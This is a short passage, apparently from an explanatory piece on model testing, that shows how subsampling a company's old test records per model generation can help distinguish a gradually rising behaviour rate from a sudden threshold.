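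The company can also reuse its old test records by discarding nine-tenths of each generation's episodes at random and checking when the behaviour now first appears. In the tenfold example, it would first appear about one generation later. If the rate had jumped from zero to 1%, the behaviour would still first appear in the same generation, because the remaining 1,000 episodes would almost certainly include an event. Seeing no change is only weak evidence of a real threshold, though, because a rate that grew a thousandfold per generation would usually give the same result.
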